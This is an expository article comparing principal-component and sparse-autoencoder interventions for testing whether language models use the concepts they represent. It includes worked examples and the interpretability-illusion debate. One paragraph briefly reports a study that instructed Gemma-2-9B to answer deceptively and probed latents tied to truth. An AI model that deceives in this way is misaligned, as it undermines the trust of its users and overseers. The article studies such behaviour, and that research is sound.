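# Testing whether language models use a concept: interventions on principal-component subspaces and on sparse-autoencoder latents

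## What it means for a model to use a concept it represents

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field often investigate how a language model represents a concept, such as the continent a city is on, and whether that representation affects what the model writes. To test for an effect, they change some of the model's internal numbers partway through a computation and observe the output. They must first choose which numbers, or combinations of numbers, to change. Two common tools for this are principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique more than a century old, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers began using for this purpose in the 2020s.

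### Activations, directions and concepts

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a competent model predicts "Europe". In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around prompts like this and tried it on Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both work on the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at every token position. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each block computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the vector equals the starting code plus all the updates so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,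 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama2-7B it is a list of 4,096 numbers. Huang and colleagues edit the activation at the last token of the city's name because the model probably gathers what it has retrieved about the city at that token.

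Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. "Lies in Europe" is a concept in this sense because it is the same information in a sentence about Paris and in one about Rome. Usually, none of the 4,096 numbers stands for such a concept on its own. Individual units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), and nothing in the architecture favours the residual stream's coordinate axes over any other set of directions.

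Researchers look for a direction in the space of activations that represents the concept. If a direction represents a concept, the length of an activation's projection onto it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should make the output reflect the concept more strongly. A concept with several values, such as "continent", may need several directions, which together span a subspace. The view that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

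### Why reading a concept does not establish its use

Suppose a researcher records the activation at the last token of many city names, labels each with the right continent, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe predicts "Europe" for Paris and is equally accurate on cities outside its training set, then the activation contains information about the continent in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This doesn't show whether the model's later layers use that information, a gap that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a disconnect between the probe and the original model.

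*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that represents a value without using it. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and returns their sum. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds *i* + *j* + *k*. The output copies the third unit and multiplies the other two by zero, so setting the unit that holds *i* + *j* to any value leaves the output unchanged. A probe still recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k* to the result.

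Networks that learn from data can also represent properties that their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes extracted such properties with high accuracy in controlled tests with synthetic data.

A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that treats patches of an image as tokens, to count objects. They trained probes to recover the count from the patches, and separately copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes on object patches recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the activation of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed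 the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used one small model, simple black shapes and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are in language models. It does show that decoding accuracy alone can't establish whether a model uses a concept.

### Testing use by intervention

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept it represents by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Common edits include ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component of the activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, at a chosen strength, to push the output toward a particular result.

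An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. In the Paris example, the researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the component at the last token of "Tokyo". The researcher then runs "Paris is in the continent of", replaces the value that "Paris" produced with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now answers "Asia", the later layers used something in the component to choose a continent. Huang and colleagues prefer this edit because the value comes from a real run, whereas most conceivable interventions force a component to values that no input would produce. Steering at an arbitrary strength can also set a component to such values.

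People often say that a successful edit "shows the model uses" the concept. That phrase can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

Sufficiency is the easiest to show. The answer "Asia" after the swap means that this edit was sufficient to change the output. This shows little on its own, because replacing the entire activation at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo" would probably also produce "Asia". That result would show which layer and position matter, but not which part of the 4,096-dimensional vector concerns continents. Some authors also use the word in a stricter sense. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps a chosen set of components, sets everything else to its average, and measures the share of the model's performance that remains, which it calls faithfulness. A swap that changes "Europe" to "Asia" does not establish sufficiency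 in this sense, because the rest of the model was intact and contributed to the answer.

If the component is necessary for the answer, ablating it should make the model lose "Europe". Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to probes in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. They repeatedly trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and measured the damage to the model's behaviour. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, they also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control, since almost any deletion might do some harm. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) used the same kind of deletion to test whether a model relies on its encoding of singular and plural. In Belinkov's review, one group of researchers concluded from their experiments that probes can find features the model uses,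 while Elazar and colleagues concluded from theirs that probes do not always do so.

A removal test can mislead by removing too little or too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes incomplete interventions, after which the model can still recover the information, from unselective ones, which damage other properties that correlate with the target. So a loss of "Europe" may come from damage to those other properties. If "Europe" survives, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that the information goes unused. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* draws the weaker conclusion that the model does not *need* the property for the task. The model may still use a component it could do without because another holds the same information.

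Specificity is the claim that the component carries this concept and no other. To test it, the researcher makes the same Tokyo swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should remain "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the component carries more than the continent. The component might instead carry the country. A country determines its continent, but not the reverse, so swapping France for Japan would change "Europe" to "Asia" as reliably as swapping the continent alone. The researcher could distinguish these two possibilities by asking about the country, but not by asking only about continents.

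Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The result depends heavily on which controls the researcher includes. A perfect score is not always attainable. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may not store two attributes separably, in which case the failure to separate them is a fact about the model that a better method would not change.

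### Two ways to divide an activation

All of these tests involve editing a chosen component, but a space of 4,096 dimensions contains infinitely many directions to choose from. PCA and SAEs each narrow the choice to a finite list.

PCA starts from a set of activations that the researcher has collected. It subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions, in order, are the principal components. Given enough data, there are as many components as the activation has dimensions, and keeping them all rotates the coordinates without losing information. A PCA subspace is the span of the components the researcher selects.

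If the prompts differ only in the city, most of the variation in the activations should come from differences between cities, and a concept that the model represents strongly should appear in a few leading principal components. Barez and colleagues see two weaknesses in this reasoning. A concept could strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the variance. Concept directions also need not be orthogonal. For example, being in Europe and being French-speaking are correlated facts about cities, and their directions may well overlap.

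SAEs address a different problem, which arises if models encode far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model could assign each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions with only slight interference, provided that few concepts are present at once. If models work this way, PCA cannot give every concept its own component.

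An SAE is meant to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, one for each unit, or latent, with nearly all of them zero. Each latent has a decoder direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions, each scaled by its latent's value. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations closely while using few latents at a time. Its dictionary of directions is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions; the SAE that Huang and colleagues trained has 16,384 latents for 4,096-dimensional activations. Unlike a full set of principal components, an SAE never rebuilds the activation exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

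Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept, and some evidence suggests that latents come closer to this than single neurons do. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated latents from a small model, Pythia-70M, as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. The study also used interventions to test subject–verb agreement. About 100 SAE units accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. These counts somewhat overstate the SAEs' advantage, because the units included reconstruction errors, each of them a whole vector, and performance collapsed without the errors from the residual stream. Because the comparison was with neurons, it also doesn't show how PCA would have done.

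Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise for other reasons, and that SAE-type methods can produce interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

Neither PCA nor a standard SAE uses the model's output to find its directions. A latent that is active for European cities and silent for all others therefore tracks the concept, as the probe does, but whether the model uses it still has to be tested. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively whether statements were true, then ranked SAE latents by alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Ablating latents from both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for latents from the probe list alone and 1% for random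 ones. When they repeated the test over five resamples with 23 latents in each set, the gap was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%, but the ordering was the same every time.

Direct comparisons of PCA with SAEs have given mixed results. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than SAEs on a benchmark of steering and concept detection, but that it can do better at locating concepts in some settings. We therefore need to ask, for a given model, layer, token position and concept, which decomposition finds what the model uses when it answers "Europe", and how we would know.

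## How each intervention edits an activation

Edits to principal components and edits to latents follow the same steps. The researcher converts an activation into coordinates, changes some of them, and converts the result back into an activation for the later layers to process. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call the conversion a featurizer in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods. They want it to be invertible, so that converting an activation and then converting it back unedited returns the original. A complete set of principal components has this property. An SAE has it only if the researcher also stores the reconstruction error, which explains much of the difference between the two kinds of edit.

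In the formulas below, h is an activation with d dimensions. The base input, with activation h_b, is the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to change, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The counterfactual input, with activation h_c, supplies the new values; an example is "Tokyo is a large city". The edited activation is h′.

### Editing principal components

Put the k chosen components, each scaled to length 1, side by side as the columns of a matrix P. Pᵀh then gives the coordinates of h along the chosen components, and PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in their span. Ablation removes this part or sets it to its average. An interchange intervention replaces it with the counterfactual's:

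h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_c − h_b)

The formula takes the difference between the two activations, projects it onto the PCA subspace, and adds the result to the base activation h_b. The part of h_b outside the subspace doesn't change. The mean that PCA subtracts cancels in the difference, so it doesn't affect a swap. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies the formula to a single component and calls the edit a rank-restricted interchange intervention.

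As the researcher adds components, h′ moves from h_b towards h_c. The distance from h′ to h_c is the length of the part of h_c − h_b outside the subspace, and it never increases as components are added. With all d components, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and h′ equals h_c, apart from rounding error.

Because the components are perpendicular, swapping the coordinate along one leaves the coordinates along the others unchanged. The swap can still affect other concepts, since a concept's direction may be a mixture of several components.

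### Editing latents

An SAE splits an activation into three parts:

h = Wz + bias + e

Here z is the list of latent values that the encoder computes from h, W is the decoder, whose column w_i is the decoder direction of latent i, and e is the reconstruction error. If the researcher changes z to z′ and leaves everything else alone, the bias and the error cancel. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the result as

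h′ = h + W(z′ − z)

The researcher can therefore edit the activation by adding each selected latent's decoder direction, scaled by the change in that latent's value, without rebuilding the activation. The common edits differ only in the new value they assign to each selected latent.

| Edit | PCA subspace | SAE latents, error kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h − PPᵀh | h − Σ z_i w_i |
| Mean ablation | h − PPᵀ(h − μ) | h + Σ (m_i − z_i) w_i |
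| Clamping to chosen values a | h + P(a − Pᵀh) | h + Σ (a_i − z_i) w_i |
| Swap | h_b + PPᵀ(h_c − h_b) | h_b + Σ (z_i(h_c) − z_i(h_b)) w_i |

Each sum runs over the selected latents, μ is the average activation, and m_i is the average value of latent i. Unlike steering, clamping adds the amount needed to bring the coordinate to the chosen value, so the amount varies from input to input. Researchers also rescale latents. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which edits models that control robots, multiplies selected latents by a factor α, which adds (α − 1)z_i w_i to the activation for each latent. A latent that is zero on an input therefore adds nothing, whatever the value of α.

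In all these cases, the encoder only supplies numbers, and the later layers receive a vector. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even an encoder with an abrupt threshold affects the model only through the size of the edit.

### A worked example with two concepts

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that the model represents two concepts along the directions d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. The strengths of the two concepts vary independently, with variance 1 for concept 1 and 4 for concept 2. The base input has strengths 2 and 1, and the counterfactual has strengths 0 and 1:

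h_b = 2·d1 + 1·d2 = (2.6, 0.8)

h_c = 0·d1 + 1·d2 = (0.6, 0.8)

The two inputs differ only in concept 1, so a good edit should lower concept 1 from 2 to 0 and leave concept 2 at 1.

An ideal SAE has one latent for each concept, with d1 and d2 as decoder directions. Swapping the first latent adds (0 − 2)·d1 = (−2, 0) to the base, which gives exactly the counterfactual, (0.6, 0.8).

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. This matrix is the sum of d1d1ᵀ times the variance of concept 1 and d2d2ᵀ times the variance of concept 2, and its rows are (2.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56). The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, about (0.696, 0.718). Its eigenvalue is about 4.42 out of a total variance of 5, so it captures about 88% of the variance. It is close to d2, the direction of the more variable concept, but isn't equal to either concept direction.

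The difference h_c − h_b is (−2, 0), and its coordinate along the first component is −2 × 0.696 = −1.392. Swapping that component therefore adds −1.392 × (0.696, 0.718), or about (−0.969, −1.000), and the edited activation is (1.631, −0.200). Dividing the second number by 0.8 gives a strength of −0.25 for concept 2, and subtracting 0.6 times that strength from the first number gives 1.78 for concept 1. The swap has barely changed concept 1, which it was supposed to remove, and has lowered concept 2 from 1, its strength in both inputs, to −0.25. A latent with a ReLU encoder can't take a negative value, because ReLU outputs zero in place of any negative number.

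Swapping only the second component does better on concept 1, lowering it to 0.22, but raises concept 2 to 2.25. Swapping both components cancels the two errors and again gives exactly h_c.

The example favors the SAE by assuming that training found both directions and that the encoder can separate them. Projecting the activation onto d1 isn't enough to separate them, because d2 also contributes to the projection, making it 2.6 for the base instead of 2. The example also puts PCA at a disadvantage, because both concepts vary in the data. If the researcher had fitted PCA to activations that differed only in concept 1, the first component would have been d1 and its swap would have been exact.

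### Three ways to treat the reconstruction error

After changing the latents, the researcher can drop the reconstruction error and pass on only the new reconstruction, Wz′ + bias, keep the base input's error, as the formulas above do, or replace it with the counterfactual's error. Mueller and colleagues keep the base error, while Huang and colleagues drop the error by converting back with the decoder alone.

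A penalty on the sum of latent values makes many SAEs sparse, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that it also shrinks the values, which introduces error. If every latent in the example comes out at 90% of its true strength, the base has latent values 1.8 and 0.9 and an error of (0.26, 0.08), and the counterfactual has latent values 0 and 0.9 and an error of (0.06, 0.08). The table shows the results of swapping the first latent alongside those of the earlier edits.

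| Edit | Edited activation | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Edit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | (2.60, 0.80) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ideal SAE, latent 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| First principal component | (1.63, −0.20) | 1.78 | −0.25 | 1.39 |
| Second principal component | (1.57, 1.80) | 0.22 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| Both principal components | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Imperfect SAE, latent 1, error kept | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
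| Imperfect SAE, latent 1, error dropped | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 2.06 |
| Imperfect SAE, latent 1, error swapped | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Keeping the reconstruction error leaves a tenth of concept 1 in a part of the activation that no latent controls. Dropping it removes concept 1 completely but also weakens concept 2, which the researcher did not mean to edit. Even with no latent changed, encoding and decoding the base lowers concept 1 from 2 to 1.8.

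Swapping the error appears to work perfectly here only because both inputs have the same concept 2 strength. If the counterfactual had a concept 2 strength of 3, its error would contain 0.3 of that concept, while the base's error would contain only 0.1. Swapping latent 1 together with the error would then raise concept 2 from 1 to 1.2. Because the error can contain some of everything the SAE failed to capture, a researcher who swaps it can't attribute the effect to the selected latents.

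*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that dropping the reconstruction error can degrade a language model about as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%. Some of this harm may come simply from how far the activation moves. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier result that substituting the reconstruction changes next-token predictions significantly more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The gap was generally smaller when the comparison used directions that followed the statistics of real activations, and it nearly vanished at layer 6. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations gradually towards a target and found that the model responded only slightly less when the target was a reconstruction than when it was a real activation.

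Some ablation experiments still drop the SAE's reconstruction error. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) encodes the activation, sets one latent to zero, decodes, inserts the result into the model, and compares the output with the original model's. The measured change combines the effect of removing the latent with the effect of dropping the error, and the SAE for the unpruned Gemma 3 model left 37% of the variance unexplained. A comparison between two groups of latents can still be valid, since the missing error affects both equally, but the size of either group's effect is hard to interpret. A null edit, which inserts the unmodified reconstruction, measures the effect of the missing error alone, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list it among the controls that such experiments need.

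Marks and colleagues avoid choosing a single treatment of the SAE's error by making it a separate component of the model, which they can patch or ablate like a latent to measure its effect. Removing the attention and MLP errors harmed subject–verb agreement less than removing the residual-stream errors. Ablating a few important units eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error left in place. The errors alone were evidently not enough for the model to perform the task, though they might be for a concept that the SAE captures less well.

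### Why swapping every latent can fall short of the counterfactual

Keeping the base error is the usual way to isolate the effect of a few latents, but it limits how far a larger swap can go. Write z_c for the counterfactual's latent values, and e_b and e_c for the two errors. If the researcher swaps every latent and keeps the base error, the edited activation is

h′ = Wz_c + bias + e_b

The first two terms are the counterfactual's reconstruction, which equals h_c − e_c. Substituting this gives

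h′ = h_c + (e_b − e_c)

Even after a researcher swaps every SAE latent, the edited activation differs from the counterfactual by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. A partial PCA swap also keeps part of the base, but the researcher can remove it by selecting the remaining components. No rule for selecting SAE latents can change information that lies in the error. So if no set of latents turns "Europe" into "Asia", the model may still use a continent direction that the SAE failed to learn.

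We can estimate the size of the miss from the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports shares between 6% and 17% for public SAEs on two small Pythia models. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest latent values at each position. If we assume that two unrelated inputs also have unrelated errors, the squared length of e_b − e_c is, on average, the same share of the squared distance between h_b and h_c. The miss is then between 25% and 41% of the distance itself (the square roots of 6% and 17%). It should be smaller for inputs with similar errors, and it is zero if the errors are identical.

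Figures for a larger model support the same conclusion. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public page of statistics on an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, gives an average activation length of 149 and an average reconstruction length of 138. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, its length is the square root of 149² − 138², or about 56, which is more than a third of the activation's length even though the two averages differ by only 11.

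A larger dictionary reduces the error, but large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the length of a small SAE's error on a token strongly predicts the length of a larger SAE's error on that token. How much the error limits a swap may therefore depend on which city's name the researcher edits.

Another drawback of keeping the base error is that the error and the latents change together. Li showed this with SAEs that keep 16 of their 32,768 latents at each position. Zeroing one latent at layer 3 of Pythia-70M changed which latents the SAE at layer 4 selected in 84% of cases. Even when a small change in the activation brings a latent into the selection, that latent jumps from zero to roughly the value of the weakest selected latent. Across the public TopK SAEs, the decoded jumps were typically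 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the actual change in the activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

Li then inserted predicted layer-4 latent values into the model while keeping the old error. The more accurate of two sets of predictions was worse at reproducing the change in the model's preference between verb forms. It missed the true change by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the less accurate set and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs, and the jumps were tiny in a ReLU SAE, whose latents rise smoothly from zero. Still, it shows that an error should stay paired with the latent values it came with, because combining the counterfactual's latents with the base's error can produce an activation that no real input would.

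In a full swap, keeping the base error can leave the edited activation farther from h_c than dropping it would. Dropping the error leaves a difference of only e_c. Keeping it makes the distance 1.41 times as large if the base error and e_c are perpendicular and equally long. For an edit to one latent, keeping the error is better, because dropping it disturbs the whole activation to make a small change.

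### Why *k* latents and *k* components are not equal budgets

Editing the same number of components and latents, such as 20 of each, does not necessarily make a comparison fair. The two edits can differ in how many directions they move the activation in, how many inputs they affect, and how far they move the activation.

Edit rank is the number of independent directions available to an edit. For k principal components it is k, and almost every pair of inputs will differ along all of them. For k latents it is the number of linearly independent decoder directions among them, which can't exceed k or d. On any particular pair of inputs, the edit usually changes the activation along far fewer directions, because only latents that are active on at least one of the two inputs can change. In the SAEs Li studied, swapping all 32,768 latents at one position alters at most 32 of them. The Gemma-2-2B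 SAE on Neuronpedia has about 80 active latents per token. A set of 100 selected latents might include five that are active for Paris or Tokyo and a different five that are active for Rome or Cairo.

A principal component can take positive and negative values, so one component can distinguish two opposite cases, while a ReLU latent covers only one of them. *ICA Lens* (2026) compares SAEs with PCA and with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. To account for the difference in sign, it treats the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features, so 20 principal components correspond to 40 latents. In its ablation tests, ICA performed best relative to SAEs when the number of ablated features was small to medium. The paper attributes this to the size of SAE dictionaries, which contain many more relevant latents to ablate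 as that number grows.

The two interventions also differ in edit norm, the length of the vector that the intervention adds. The vector added by a PCA swap is never longer than h_c − h_b, because it is only a part of that vector. A latent swap has no such bound, because its directions overlap. In the two-concept example, raising both latents by 1 moves the activation by 1.79, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 moves it by 0.89. Both edits would have length 1.41 if the directions were perpendicular.

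Because of the same overlap, editing one latent also changes the activation's projections onto other decoder directions. Moving the activation by δ along w_j changes its projection onto w_k by δ(w_j · w_k). Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, studied a theoretical model whose output depends on such projections. They bounded the gap between an ideal isolated edit and the actual one, and the part of the bound due to the edit is proportional to δ² times the sum of the squared inner products of w_j with all other directions. That sum is zero for principal components. Among the SAEs they trained with different penalties on overlap, the one with no penalty had the most overlap, so ordinary training alone doesn't seem to make decoder directions perpendicular. Whether these side effects matter in a real model depends on how the later layers use the activation.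 If those layers can separate d1 from d2, as the ideal encoder does, overlap alone causes no harm.

Matching the norms of two edits removes one difference between them, but edits with equal norms can still have very different effects. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. The edit to the first-ranked latent had four times the norm of the other edit. The researchers chose this example after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

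For small edits, the reason is simple. Let g be the gradient of the output, the vector that gives its sensitivity to each dimension of the activation. To a first approximation, an edit changes the output by the inner product of g with the added vector. Swapping a single component p therefore has the effect

(g · p) × (p · (h_c − h_b))

An edit perpendicular to g has no effect, however long it is. The effects of swapping each component in a complete set add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. Some of these effects may be positive and others negative, so swapping one component can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. In the example, if the output depends only on concept 2, swapping the whole activation leaves the output unchanged, but swapping the first component lowers it by 1.25 and swapping the second raises it by 1.25. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives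 a general form of this additive relation and compares the size of every method's effect with that of swapping the whole activation. A latent swap that cannot reach h_c may also change the output more than swapping the whole activation would.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

For principal components, zero and mean ablation differ by PPᵀμ, the part of the average activation that lies in the subspace. Both remove all variation along the chosen components, but zero ablation also shifts every activation by this constant vector, possibly outside the region where real activations lie. "Setting the coordinates to zero" can describe either method. If the researcher computes the coordinates after subtracting μ, as PCA normally does, setting them to zero is mean ablation.

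How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on how far the average activation is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated individual units, not principal components, in seven language models and compared the drops in grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, where averages were often well away from zero.

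Zero is usually an ordinary value for a latent, because the latent is inactive on most tokens. Zero ablation therefore changes only the inputs on which the latent is active, while mean ablation changes nearly all inputs, because it also raises the latent to its average wherever it was inactive. Suppose a latent for European cities is 4 on European cities such as Paris and 0 on others such as Tokyo, and half the cities in the data are European. Zero ablation sets the latent to 0 on Paris and leaves Tokyo unchanged. Mean ablation sets it to 2 on both, which makes Tokyo look partly European.

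If a latent is active on only one token in a hundred, its average is small, so mean ablation and zero ablation have nearly the same effect. But mean-ablating thousands of latents at once turns them all on weakly, a pattern that a sparse encoder would never output. Zero ablation causes a problem when a latent is active on every prompt in the task. Zero is then an unusual value, and setting the latent to zero removes something common to all the prompts along with whatever distinguishes them. Marks and colleagues reduce both problems in their agreement experiments by using a separate average for each token position, so that a latent that is always active on the subject noun keeps its usual value there. When they have single inputs instead of contrasting pairs, they estimate each latent's importance by setting it to zero.

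## Theoretical reasons a successful intervention can mislead

As the formula for small edits showed, editing along a direction changes the answer only if the two inputs differ along it and the output is sensitive to it. But the difference and the sensitivity can come from unrelated components of the direction. A well-known argument against intervention evidence starts from this fact.

### The subspace illusion

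Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed directions of this kind. One part of the direction is causally disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two inputs but no later computation reads it. The other part is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output but it takes almost the same value on every input in the task. Swapping either part alone does nothing. If both parts have length 1 and are perpendicular, the mixed direction is

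v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Suppose the two inputs differ by c along the disconnected part. Swapping their components along v then moves the activation by c/2 along each part. Only the movement along the dormant part affects the later layers, even though the inputs did not differ along that part.

Their example is a tiny network that returns its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output. For a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the hidden values are h_b = (1, 0, 1) and h_c = (5, 0, 5).

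| What the researcher swaps | Edited hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| First and second values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as swapping the third value, even though the second value is zero on every real input. Swapping the component along (1, −1, 0)/√2 has an equal and opposite effect, so swapping the first and second values together has no net effect.

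Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small using distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns which subspace best produces the expected output when its activations are swapped between prompts. The model can complete sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John visit a shop and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, whose output indicates whether the repeated name came first or second, and to later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. That work found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

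Makelov and colleagues trained one direction on the hidden values of that MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference remains and higher values mean it has reversed. Swapping the MLP direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but swapping the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, slightly increased it.

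The MLP multiplies its 3,072 hidden values by a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space, called the matrix's nullspace, affect nothing downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in the nullspace, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The residual-stream direction reduced the preference by 140.7%. Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads. The reduction was still 127.5%.

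Two further results suggest that the MLP direction reveals little about what the MLP learned. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. In the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found MLP directions that changed factual answers, such as the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, but removing the nullspace part of these directions eliminated the effect.

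Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input contains the concept, so its hidden values will usually separate the concept's values somewhere in the nullspace. Some other combination of hidden values will be able to write to the residual-stream direction that the later component reads. The sum of the two is an illusory direction, whether or not the MLP contributes to the task. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which every update at a token position must pass through.

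### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, repeated the experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and got much the same numbers, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the results.

They preferred to judge a direction by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The MLP direction scored about 4% and the residual-stream direction about 70%. On this view, DAS failed to find anything in the MLP, and there was no illusion to explain. They also showed that a large fall in preference need not change any answers. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the model still answers correctly. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure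 by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three contributions as large as this one would change it.

The factual-recall experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on other facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer and would probably not generalise.

Wu and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that the nullspace test can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues consider the third value the genuine direction, but part of it lies in the nullspace of the output weights. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and swapped the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the swap had only 20% of its original effect.

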